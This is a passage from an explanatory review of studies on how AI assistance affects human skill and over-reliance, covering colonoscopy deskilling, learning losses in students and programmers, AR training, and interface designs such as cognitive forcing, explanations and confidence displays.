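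The results from days with AI are another reason for caution. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the 28.4 per cent from before they had any AI, even though the same device had raised detection by about a fifth in an earlier trial. A change in the patients or the workload would lower the rate on both kinds of day. Deskilling could do the same, but only if the doctors had become so much worse within three months that the software couldn't make up for it.

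Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a short period for reasons unrelated to AI. Their experience also makes it unlikely that they forgot what an adenoma looks like, so if AI did cause the drop, it more plausibly changed how they searched. In an earlier experiment, people's eyes travelled less far across the screen when AI was marking polyps, and doctors could carry that habit over to procedures without AI.

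If the drop is real, some trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI. These trials compare the same doctors with and without the software, so a decline in their unaided work makes the software look better. The Veterans study largely avoids this problem because its comparison hospitals did not have the device.

### A Japanese study that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese endoscopy centre for three years and found no decline. The centre put detection software in half of its rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They classed doctors as high detectors if they had found adenomas in at least 25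 per cent of patients before the software arrived, and otherwise as low detectors.

The researchers tracked each group over time with a running total called a cumulative sum. In its simplest form, with an expected detection rate of 25 per cent, the total rises by 0.75 for each patient in whom a doctor finds an adenoma and falls by 0.25 for each patient in whom they don't. The total stays near zero if the doctor performs as expected, and a steepening upward curve means they are improving.

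High detectors improved over time even in the rooms without AI. Low detectors did better with AI, but their performance without it did not change significantly.

An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. That claim is too strong because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Three years of ordinary practice might have improved the high detectors as much or more. The editorial acknowledges that the study covered one centre and no beginners, and that developers of the software were among the researchers. It also wrongly describes the Polish decline as happening after AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced doctors. The Polish clinics were still using the software, and all the doctors were experienced.

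Henry and East (2026) suggest in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that the software may distract doctors from serious growths by encouraging them to look for trivial ones. They base this on the Japanese data, in which the reported rate of invasive cancer was 1.8 per cent without AI and 0.7 per cent with it.

The Japanese team's *Reply to Henry and East* reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. Thirty-one cancers among 2,356 patients would be 1.3 per cent, so the published percentages are probably shares of the growths found, not of the patients. Because doctors with AI find more small growths, cancers would make up a smaller share of their total even if they missed none. The raw numbers avoid this distortion, and although high-grade adenomas were about equally common (79 without AI and 72 with it), there were still about twice as many cancers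 without AI.

The reply argues that the cancers, which averaged two centimetres across, were too large for the software to have made much difference to whether doctors saw them. It concludes that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching missed. That is plausible, but such differences could also have affected the unassisted detection rates.

### Norwegian doctors before, during and after AI

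*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, published June 2026) describes a trial in which 13 Norwegian doctors did a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome measure was the number of patients with at least one polyp of five millimetres or more, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp was.

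| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped only the inexperienced doctors, and neither group's unassisted performance changed significantly. The apparent rise among the inexperienced doctors, from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage, so the overall figure depended heavily on the other four.

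Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The doctors in the Polish study were still using AI on other days when they were tested, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, which may have given them time to recover their old habits. But the Norwegian trial did not measure unassisted performance during the AI stage, so it cannot show whether that performance had dropped.

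The two results also conflict less than they appear to. For the experienced Norwegians, the 95 per cent interval ran from 24 per cent lower odds of finding a polyp to 12 per cent higher odds. In Poland, it ran from 47 to 11 per cent lower odds of finding an adenoma. A true reduction in the odds of about 15 or 20 per cent would be compatible with both, although one study counted polyps and the other adenomas.

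The experienced Norwegian doctors are also a weak test of deskilling because the software didn't improve their results, and doctors who ignore an aid have little reason to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors did benefit from it, but their last stage came about 17 months after their first, and we might expect them to improve in that time. Without a group that never had AI, it's hard to tell whether their unchanged performance was a normal plateau or a missed chance to learn.

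None of these studies tested what happens when an expert uses AI for every case over many years. Doctors in Poland and Japan did about half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they practiced regularly, whereas the accountants who lost their software had gone years without doing the calculations. The colonoscopy studies are therefore better evidence about whether people search less carefully soon after working with AI than about whether they eventually forget how to do the job.

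Even a real loss of skill may be acceptable if the aid is nearly always available. Suppose an aid raises performance by g points when it is on, but the habits it creates lower performance by l points when it is off. It improves results overall if it is on for more than l ÷ (g + l) of the time. With a gain of five points and a loss of six, this threshold is about 55 per cent. A hospital that used the software for nine patients in ten would still be much better off, provided the missed adenomas were no more serious than the extra ones found.

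### Learners who get the answers

Learners have no earlier skill to fall back on. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of AI on high-school mathematics. One group of students practised with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot, another with a version designed as a tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

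During practice, students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI. Students who had used the tutor largely avoided this harm, but they did no better in the exam than those who had practised without AI.

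These are relative changes, not percentage points. If students without AI scored 30 out of 100 in both practice and the exam, the chatbot group would have scored about 44 in practice and 25 in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought the chatbot was helping.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether the same thing happens to adults learning at work. Fifty-two programmers who regularly used Python had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. All of them then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI.

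The programmers who had used AI averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those who had not. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15 per cent. The AI users were not significantly faster, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to the assistant, up to 11 minutes in total. All of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second.

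The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them. The gap is worrying because people need the same ability to catch an AI's mistakes. In terms of the formula for team accuracy, someone who learned with AI might be more likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to find the right answer after rejecting it.

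Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
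| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people who used AI in the last three ways averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 per cent. The two people with the highest average also had AI write their code but then worked out what it did, so having AI write the code was not necessarily harmful.

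However, people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more capable, and might have done even better without AI. The groups who used it in different ways were also tiny. The overall gap between people with and without AI is stronger evidence because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who had access to it.

The assistant was a chatbot running GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less when they use AI agents, which do more of the work without being asked, whereas a programmer using a chatbot still has to think about what to ask.

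### Giving up sooner

Bastani's students and Shen and Tamkin's programmers did worse on their final tests, but neither result shows whether they were less able or less willing to try. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tried to separate these explanations by adding a "skip" button. (This is a different team from the one that tested the X-ray overlay.) Participants solved fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone.

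| Experiment | People analysed | Correct, after using AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but participants with AI could pass by copying its answers, even if they couldn't do fractions. This rule removed about a quarter of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group.

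In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone before the practice began and used the results to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so both groups lost an aid. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The harm to performance is therefore better established than the loss of persistence mentioned in the paper's title, although the reading experiment found both.

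Participants also received the same payment whether they solved a problem or skipped it, so they had little reason to persist. People whose job depends on the answer might respond differently when they lose access to an assistant.

As with the programmers, how people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had used it mainly to get answers. These people solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints and 77 per cent for the group without AI. The few in the AI group who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89 per cent, although they had scored about the same as everyone else on the earlier test. More determined people may have chosen to work alone, so the result doesn't prove that asking for hints protects learning.

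The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and participants did the final problems right after the practice. People who copied answers had practiced less, which could explain their lower scores even if their existing ability was unharmed. A few more problems without AI might have closed the gap. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the gap lasted even an hour, so their experiments can't show what years of daily use would do.

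Some people in Liu and colleagues' comparison group may also have used AI during practice when they weren't supposed to, in which case the real effect of AI on learning could be larger than the one they measured. In Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 25 to 35 per cent of people in the group without AI used it anyway, which is why the final study relied on screen recordings.

### Consultants doing data science

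Some learners who rely on AI do not fall behind. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave management consultants at Boston Consulting Group data-science tasks outside their normal work. One group had training in ChatGPT and could use it, while the other had training in using ordinary web resources, such as a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of the 573 who began, 487 completed both assigned tasks. The tasks were too hard for ChatGPT to solve alone, so people had to contribute something themselves.

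Consultants who used ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher on a coding task than those who didn't, 20 points higher on statistics and 17 points higher on a prediction task. When all the participants then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, the two groups did equally well. A later version of the paper, *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, calls the gains temporary for this reason.

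The consultants did much better with the AI and showed no measurable loss after it was removed. They fared better than the school students, perhaps because the consultants without AI didn't learn much either. Most participants had little or no coding experience, and beginners may learn very little from struggling with an unfamiliar programming language for 90 minutes.

Five questions are also a crude test, so a modest gain or loss in coding skill would have been easy to miss. One question asked for the probability of three heads in three coin tosses, which many consultants could presumably have answered before the experiment.

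Using ChatGPT made the consultants worse at judging what it could do. Afterwards, those who had used it rated its chances of solving four problems beyond its ability five to ten percentage points higher than those who hadn't.

### When assistance teaches

Customer support provides the best evidence that people can learn from AI while working with it. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied more than 5,000 support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI to suggest replies during text chats. The AI helped agents resolve 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents improved the most, while the most experienced became slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

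The system sometimes failed unexpectedly, which let the researchers see how agents worked without it. During these outages, agents still handled chats faster than they had before they got the AI, especially if they had used it for a long time. This suggests that they had learned from its suggestions and were not just copying them.

An outage is a less controlled test than an exam, and faster chats aren't necessarily better. But the setting should help people learn. The AI was trained on conversations that included those of the company's best agents, and its suggestions reflected patterns in their work, so newer agents were seeing examples of good work. Unlike someone who asks for an answer and copies it, they had to decide whether each suggestion suited the customer, and they could soon tell from the customer's response whether it had worked.

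Detection software may teach trainee doctors in a similar way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI with three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The researchers then examined the first 1,000 colonoscopies each doctor did without AI after training.

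The doctors trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients, compared with 30.3 per cent for the others. They also found more sessile lesions (12.5 against 7.1 per cent), which are flat and easy to overlook. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the doctors learned to inspect the bowel more carefully because of frequent alerts during training. These doctors seemed to take about a minute longer over the inspection, though the times were missing for 38 per cent of patients.

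This result is encouraging, and the opposite of what Dominitz feared for trainees. But the study compared only six doctors, in two groups of three, and the statistical analysis treated it as a comparison of 6,000 patients. Detection rates vary widely between doctors. In the Norwegian trial, the experienced doctors' rates ranged from 12 to 37 per cent before they had used any AI. The five-point gap between the two groups could easily come from which doctors happened to be in each.

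In these studies, people seem to learn more when the AI leaves them work that exercises the skill. A student who gets the full solution to an equation has nothing left to practise. A trainee who sees a green box around a possible polyp still has to look at the tissue, decide whether it is a polyp and remove it. The trainee later learns from the laboratory report what it was.

### Learning from augmented reality

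An AR arrow pointing to a bolt falls somewhere between these cases. The mechanic still does the physical work, but the arrow shows what to do next. Tang expected AR to help people remember, while Bainbridge doubted that people would learn much from effortless displays.

Gavish and colleagues tested AR as a training method in *Evaluating virtual reality and augmented reality training for industrial maintenance and assembly tasks* (2015). Forty experienced technicians learned to assemble an electronic actuator, a device that moves part of a machine. One group practised with AR guidance, and another on the real device with a filmed demonstration. Two more groups tested virtual reality in the same way. All the technicians then did the real task.

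Technicians who trained with AR left fewer errors uncorrected than those who used the film, but their training took longer. The size of the benefit is uncertain because each group had only about ten people. The extra training time could also explain some of the benefit, since people usually remember more of a task they have spent longer on.

Büttner, Prilla and Röcker's *Augmented Reality Training for Industrial Assembly Work* (2020) tested memory over a longer period. People learned an assembly task over several sessions from a human trainer, a paper manual or an AR system that projected instructions onto the workbench. After 24 hours, the AR group was slower and remembered the steps less accurately than the group taught by a person. But once people had learned the task properly, the training method made no difference to how accurately they remembered it in the long term.

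AR's one advantage was that its immediate feedback prevented people from learning a step wrongly and then practising the mistake. Someone who misreads a paper manual may repeat the error in every session. Similarly, overlays in Tang's Duplo experiment mostly prevented errors that followed from an earlier mistake.

These results don't strongly support either Tang or Bainbridge. People can learn a sequence of steps from AR and carry it out later without help, but they don't appear to remember it better than people who learned it in other ways. An employer might still choose AR for training because a projector, unlike a skilled trainer, is available at any hour.

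Both experiments tested whether people could reproduce a fixed procedure that the guidance had always shown correctly. Maintenance often also requires working out why a machine has stopped or what to do when a part doesn't match the instructions. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss in finding errors, a skill that people practise only when something goes wrong. A mechanic who has followed arrows through a hundred routine repairs might remember every step but have had little practice at diagnosing faults. A trainer could test for this by removing the headset and giving the mechanic an engine with a fault that the arrows had never covered.

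## Interface designs that make people check advice

School students who practised mathematics with a chatbot that gave answers did worse in a later exam, while those whose chatbot gave hints mostly avoided this harm. When Liu and colleagues tested their X-ray overlay in a university building, people accepted about twice as much wrong advice with the overlay as with a map. People who think design determines the outcome start from comparisons like these, in which the interface differed but the people and the AI were much the same.

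Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason why design should matter so much. They argue that accepting wrong advice is often a choice, though not always a conscious one, in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. People rarely send their boss an automatic reply to an important email, and they correct a voice assistant that has misheard them, because in these situations checking is easy or a mistake could have serious consequences.

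By the earlier rule, checking is worthwhile when p × d × L > c. A designer can make a check quicker or easier (c), make it more likely to reveal an error (d), or show people which advice is likely to be wrong (p). An employer can also raise L, the checker's loss from a mistake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which people with access to a language model almost stopped admitting that they didn't know an answer, although the model's advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants sought and followed the advice less and got more answers right, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

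To improve team accuracy, a design has to lower b, the acceptance of wrong advice, without lowering a, the acceptance of right advice, too much. Making people suspicious of all advice does little good because it lowers both. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, a drop of one percentage point in a cancels out a nine-point drop in b, even if people always find the right answer after rejecting wrong advice.

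### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions of cognitive forcing with a simulated AI that suggested healthier meals. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and had to choose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then pick a replacement with a similar flavour. For a quarter of the meals, the AI suggested replacing the wrong ingredient.

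Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Cognitive forcing took one of three forms: participants decided first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The analysis covered 199 people, and these results are for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
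|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut the acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. It made no detectable difference to accuracy over all the meals. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of meals with wrong advice, which alone should have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points, but overall accuracy rose by only one. Accuracy on the meals with right advice must therefore have fallen, from roughly 72 to 67 per cent. Forcing made people more selective, since they resisted wrong advice more than right advice, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

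The three versions gave similar results. A button that reveals the arrow would probably be the easiest to build into a headset, but the groups were too small to show that it works as well as having people decide first.

Participants rated the forcing interfaces as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64) but no more mentally demanding. They liked them slightly less on average, though that difference could be due to chance. The dislike was clearest among people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice from 77 to 57 per cent in this half of the sample and from 50 to 37 per cent in the other half, where the drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues are concerned that forcing mainly helps people who already do well. The evidence for that is thin, because after wrong advice both halves chose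 the right ingredient much more often with forcing, by 21 and 17 points.

A forced wait can take more time than it saves. Suppose a headset makes a mechanic wait 30 seconds for every arrow, and this prevents them from following 16 of every 100 wrong arrows. If following a wrong arrow wastes an hour, the wait saves time overall only when more than about five arrows in 100 are wrong, assuming it never leads the mechanic to reject a right arrow. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing steps like this only for the few decisions where they are likely to help most.

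A different forcing step, having people write a brief reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion, worked better with a language model's advice. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran an experiment in a US university course where students wrote short proposals for a data analysis. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions, including four that the researchers had designed to be flawed. One of the four cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, another recommended an irrelevant source of data, a third misinterpreted possible results, and the fourth suggested a structure that didn't suit the proposal. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, about half only had to accept or reject each suggestion, and the others also had to write a reason.

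Students who gave reasons accepted 41 per cent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 per cent for the other students. They accepted 86 per cent of the sound suggestions, compared with 81 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Designers want this result because the students who gave reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions, with no sign that they accepted fewer sound ones.

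Many of the reasons were shallow. One student defended a fictitious reference with "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected all the flawed suggestions in exactly the same few words. Students had to explain rejections as well as acceptances, so the requirement made both choices more tedious. It may have worked mainly by slowing students down. Among those who didn't accept everything, the median time for all eight decisions rose from two minutes to nearly five, or about 22 seconds more per suggestion.

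Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how common bad suggestions are. In the experiment, half the suggestions were flawed, and students spent about three extra minutes for each flawed one they avoided. If one in 20 were flawed and students behaved the same way, they would spend about half an hour extra for each one avoided. They might also become less careful after a long run of good suggestions.

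The wording of a forcing question also matters, and designers can't rely on users to tell them which wording works. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed, some did both, and the rest did neither.

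Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance significantly more than what-if questions did, but not significantly more than no questions, although the paper's abstract presents them as the most effective. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, people who answered questions about assumptions judged the drafts less accurately than people who answered none. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, but the people who answered them accepted flawed drafts most often. The experiment gives little reason to add either kind of question.

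### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help people check

A designer can give people the AI's reasons instead of slowing them down. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested whether this helps people classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative, and answer questions from a US law-school admission test. They chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants, so that each had a fair chance of correcting the other. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the test questions.

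Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others, in groups of around 100, also saw an explanation. For a review, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and for a law-school question it was a short written argument.

On all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent when shown the AI's answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when also shown an explanation of the answer. Adding explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. On beer reviews and law-school questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

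This happens because this kind of explanation supports whatever answer the AI has given. Suppose a review opens with praise and ends in disappointment, and the AI wrongly labels it positive. The AI highlights the praise, so a reader who checks the highlights finds real support for the wrong answer and may not read to the end. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could easily spot its mistakes there and had learned to rely on it less.

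Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less on the uncertain cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve, which suggests they rejected right answers along with wrong ones. Explanations written by a person were no more effective than the AI's, although participants rated them as more useful.

Vasconcelos et al. found that one kind of explanation reduced over-reliance. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route as a coloured line through the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the line crossed a wall, so people could check the suggestion by following the line instead of solving the maze themselves.

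In the first experiment, with 340 people, the line made no detectable difference in 10-by-10 or 25-by-25-square mazes. In 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong suggestions and chose the right exit more often. In a second experiment, Vasconcelos et al. replaced the line with written directions such as "left, up, right". These described the route just as fully but took more effort to follow, and people accepted more wrong suggestions than they did with the line.

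These results fit the idea that people check advice more when checking takes less effort. The line saves little effort in a small maze, which is already easy to solve, but in a large one it replaces a long search with a quick check. Highlighted words in a review don't save as much effort, because readers still have to read the rest of the text to see whether the AI missed something.

However, the researchers built a visible fault into every wrong explanation. A real AI may explain a wrong answer without any obvious fault, and language models are particularly good at writing plausible arguments. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), earlier research found that explanations can make people rely more on language models, while sources can help people reject wrong answers. A source lets the reader compare the answer with something the model didn't write, but only if the source exists and the reader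 looks at it. Some of the students in Tao and colleagues' experiment accepted suggestions that came with fictitious references.

An AR system can often let users check its advice at a glance, for example by showing a picture of the correct bolt beside the arrow. A paragraph explaining the system's choice would take longer to read and might only make a wrong arrow more convincing.

### Showing how sure the AI is

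A confidence display estimates how likely each piece of advice is to be wrong, so that people can concentrate on checking the least reliable advice. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong on eight reviews in each set of 50, and seven of those were among the 25 about which it was less confident. Someone who checked only those 25 would examine seven of the eight errors with half the effort of checking all 50.

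This worked because the researchers had first corrected the AI's confidence scores, which did not originally match how often it was right. The approach also leaves the eighth error, which people are less likely to catch because the display gives them a reason not to look. If that error is the dangerous one, the saved effort may not be worth it.

People use confidence scores, but often crudely. Bansal and colleagues analysed participants' written comments and found that 90 people mentioned using the scores. Of these, 24 described a cut-off, usually above 80 per cent, beyond which they tended to accept the AI's answer. A cut-off is a sensible way to save effort, but people chose theirs intuitively, and the right one depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

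Confidence displays are popular, but the evidence that they reduce over-reliance is limited. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, every group with AI saw the confidence scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed to the good results. Buçinca and colleagues compared a group that saw only the AI's explanation with a group that also saw a message giving the AI's confidence whenever that confidence was low. The group that saw the message did no better.

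Language models can also express uncertainty in words. *Is That Clear?* cites research in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed uncertainty in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but". This is an improvement only if the answers people reject are mostly wrong. Numerical probabilities can also help, as GPT-4o's did in Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment when people had to judge every statement.

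A headset could use a dashed arrow to show that its advice is uncertain, which a mechanic could read faster than a percentage. The mechanic would probably check dashed arrows more and solid ones less, so the design's safety would depend on how reliably the system chose when to use a solid line.

### A chatbot for judging the news

How an assistant talks to people may also affect how well they manage without it later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants decided whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed each one with a chatbot, and decided again. Finally, they judged some new items alone.

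The chatbot, which used GPT-4o and a web search, tried to persuade people of the right answer. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. The study therefore shows how people respond to advice that is nearly always right, but not whether any style of conversation helps them catch bad advice.

Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points when people discussed an item with the chatbot. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81 per cent of conversations, and those who started with the right answer almost always kept it.

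People did not get better at judging news on their own. When they judged new items right after using the chatbot, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first, almost entirely because they recognised fewer fakes. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a fall from the level before the study began, but both measurements came just after people had used AI. Accuracy at the start of sessions, before people used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the four weeks, which could be due to chance.

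Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger drop came at least partly from tiredness or short-lived dependence on the chatbot, from which people partly recovered between sessions. No group did the same tasks without AI, so fading interest or harder items in the last session could also have contributed. The study is better evidence that a month of persuasive conversations taught people little than that it damaged their judgement.

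To find out which conversations helped, the researchers had a language model label the strategies in each one. They then correlated each strategy with accuracy on fake items. A positive correlation means that people did better when the conversation included the strategy.

| What the chatbot did | Correlation with accuracy during the conversation | Correlation with accuracy alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|
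| Asked guiding questions | −0.18 | +0.29 |
| Probed further over several messages | −0.12 | +0.19 |
| Pointed out signs of a manipulated image | +0.23 | +0.18 |
| Asked how confident the person was | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Played devil's advocate | −0.56 | −0.24 |

Danry told MIT News that an AI that tells people the answer is more likely to make them rely on it, while one that asks questions is better at getting them to learn, though asking takes more time and effort. The table only partly supports this, since people who were asked about their confidence had the worst results afterwards.

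The correlations are also weak evidence of cause. Nobody assigned people to conversation styles at random, and the chatbot adapted its replies to what each person wrote. Guiding questions were more strongly correlated with accuracy before the day's conversation (+0.46) than after it. People may have learned from questions in earlier sessions, but people who were already good at spotting fakes may also have had conversations with more guiding questions. The correlation with accuracy afterwards was only just statistically significant, and with 21 strategies to test, about one would reach that level by chance. The mathematics tutor is better evidence for giving hints rather than answers, because that comparison didn't depend on how each student chose to talk to it.

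### An AR assistant that looks for the wearer's mistakes

*RegulAR* is an AR assistant that checks the person's work, unlike the designs described so far, which are meant to make people check the AI. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026) built it after watching six people follow AR instructions for tasks such as baking a cake in a mug. Participants often paused to ask whether they had done a step correctly and whether they could move on, which ordinary step-by-step guidance didn't tell them.

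RegulAR uses a language model to turn written instructions into a graph of steps. Each step, such as preparing a batter, contains small actions, such as adding three tablespoons of flour. Links show which steps the wearer must finish before starting others. The wearer can usually do the actions within a step in any order, so the system can distinguish a harmless change of order from a missed step.

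Every five seconds, the system sends recent images from the headset's camera to an AI model, along with the current state of the graph. The model estimates which action the wearer is doing and whether it is in progress, complete or wrong. If the action belongs to a step that the wearer shouldn't have reached yet, the system infers that they have skipped something. The model itself checks for three other kinds of error: doing an action differently from the instructions, adding an extra action, and failing to get the intended result, for example by pouring a liquid into the wrong container.

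The system next estimates how much the error matters. It gives each affected action a score, s, by multiplying the action's importance by the risk from the error. An action is more important if many later actions depend on it and if it comes early in the task. The scores combine as

impact = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₙ)

so two affected actions with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 give an impact of 0.44. The total can't exceed 1 however many actions the error affects. A higher impact makes the display less transparent and harder to miss. The wearer gets a message about what happened, why it matters and how to recover. When one participant added cocoa powder to scrambled eggs, RegulAR explained the problem and told them to start again from cracking the eggs. Someone who stirred with a spoon instead of a fork got only a mild suggestion.

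Twelve people tested the system by cooking scrambled eggs in a microwave and making a scented candle. They did one task with RegulAR and the other with an assistant that used the same AI model and instructions but no graph. Ye and colleagues then compared the systems' logs with what had happened. The totals below add up their figures for the four kinds of error.

| | RegulAR | Assistant without graph |
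|---|---|---|
| Actions identified correctly | 90% | 69% |
| Real errors detected | About 88 of 109 | About 52 of 72 |
| False detections of errors | 26 | 81 |

RegulAR made fewer false detections mostly because it wrongly reported a skipped step five times, compared with 45 times for the assistant without a graph. Even so, nearly a quarter of the errors RegulAR reported were not real. The figures also overstate how well both systems detected errors, because Ye and colleagues didn't score error detection when a system had misidentified the action.

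Participants rated RegulAR 6.1 out of 7 for helping them recognise errors, compared with 4.0 for the other assistant, and 10 of the 12 said they would choose it in future. They reported no significant difference in mental demand or effort. These results are mostly opinions from a small group, and the study did not directly measure how quickly or completely people recovered from their mistakes.

Half of the participants noticed that some warnings came too late. A system that checks every five seconds can miss a quick action, and network delays make its warnings later still. Checking more often would take more computing power, and acting on less evidence would probably produce more false alarms. Earlier warnings would also interrupt people who were about to notice the mistake themselves. Some participants wanted continuous guidance, while others preferred to ask for help. Ye and colleagues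 also saw people leave decisions to the assistant when they were unsure. Waiting for the wearer to ask would protect their independence, but they may not ask until after they have made the mistake.

A system that watches for mistakes can also make them. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that RegulAR sometimes misinterpreted what the wearer was doing and gave wrong help as a result. It occasionally mistook a normal action, such as operating the cooktop, for an unwanted extra one. It also relies mainly on camera images, which don't directly show things like temperature. RegulAR interpreted these images with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and fairly old model, so a newer one would probably do better. But a wearer who trusts the assistant to notice errors may stop looking for them. The assistant that lacked a graph kept suggesting that one participant add milk that was already in the bowl, and the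 participant ended up with over-diluted eggs.

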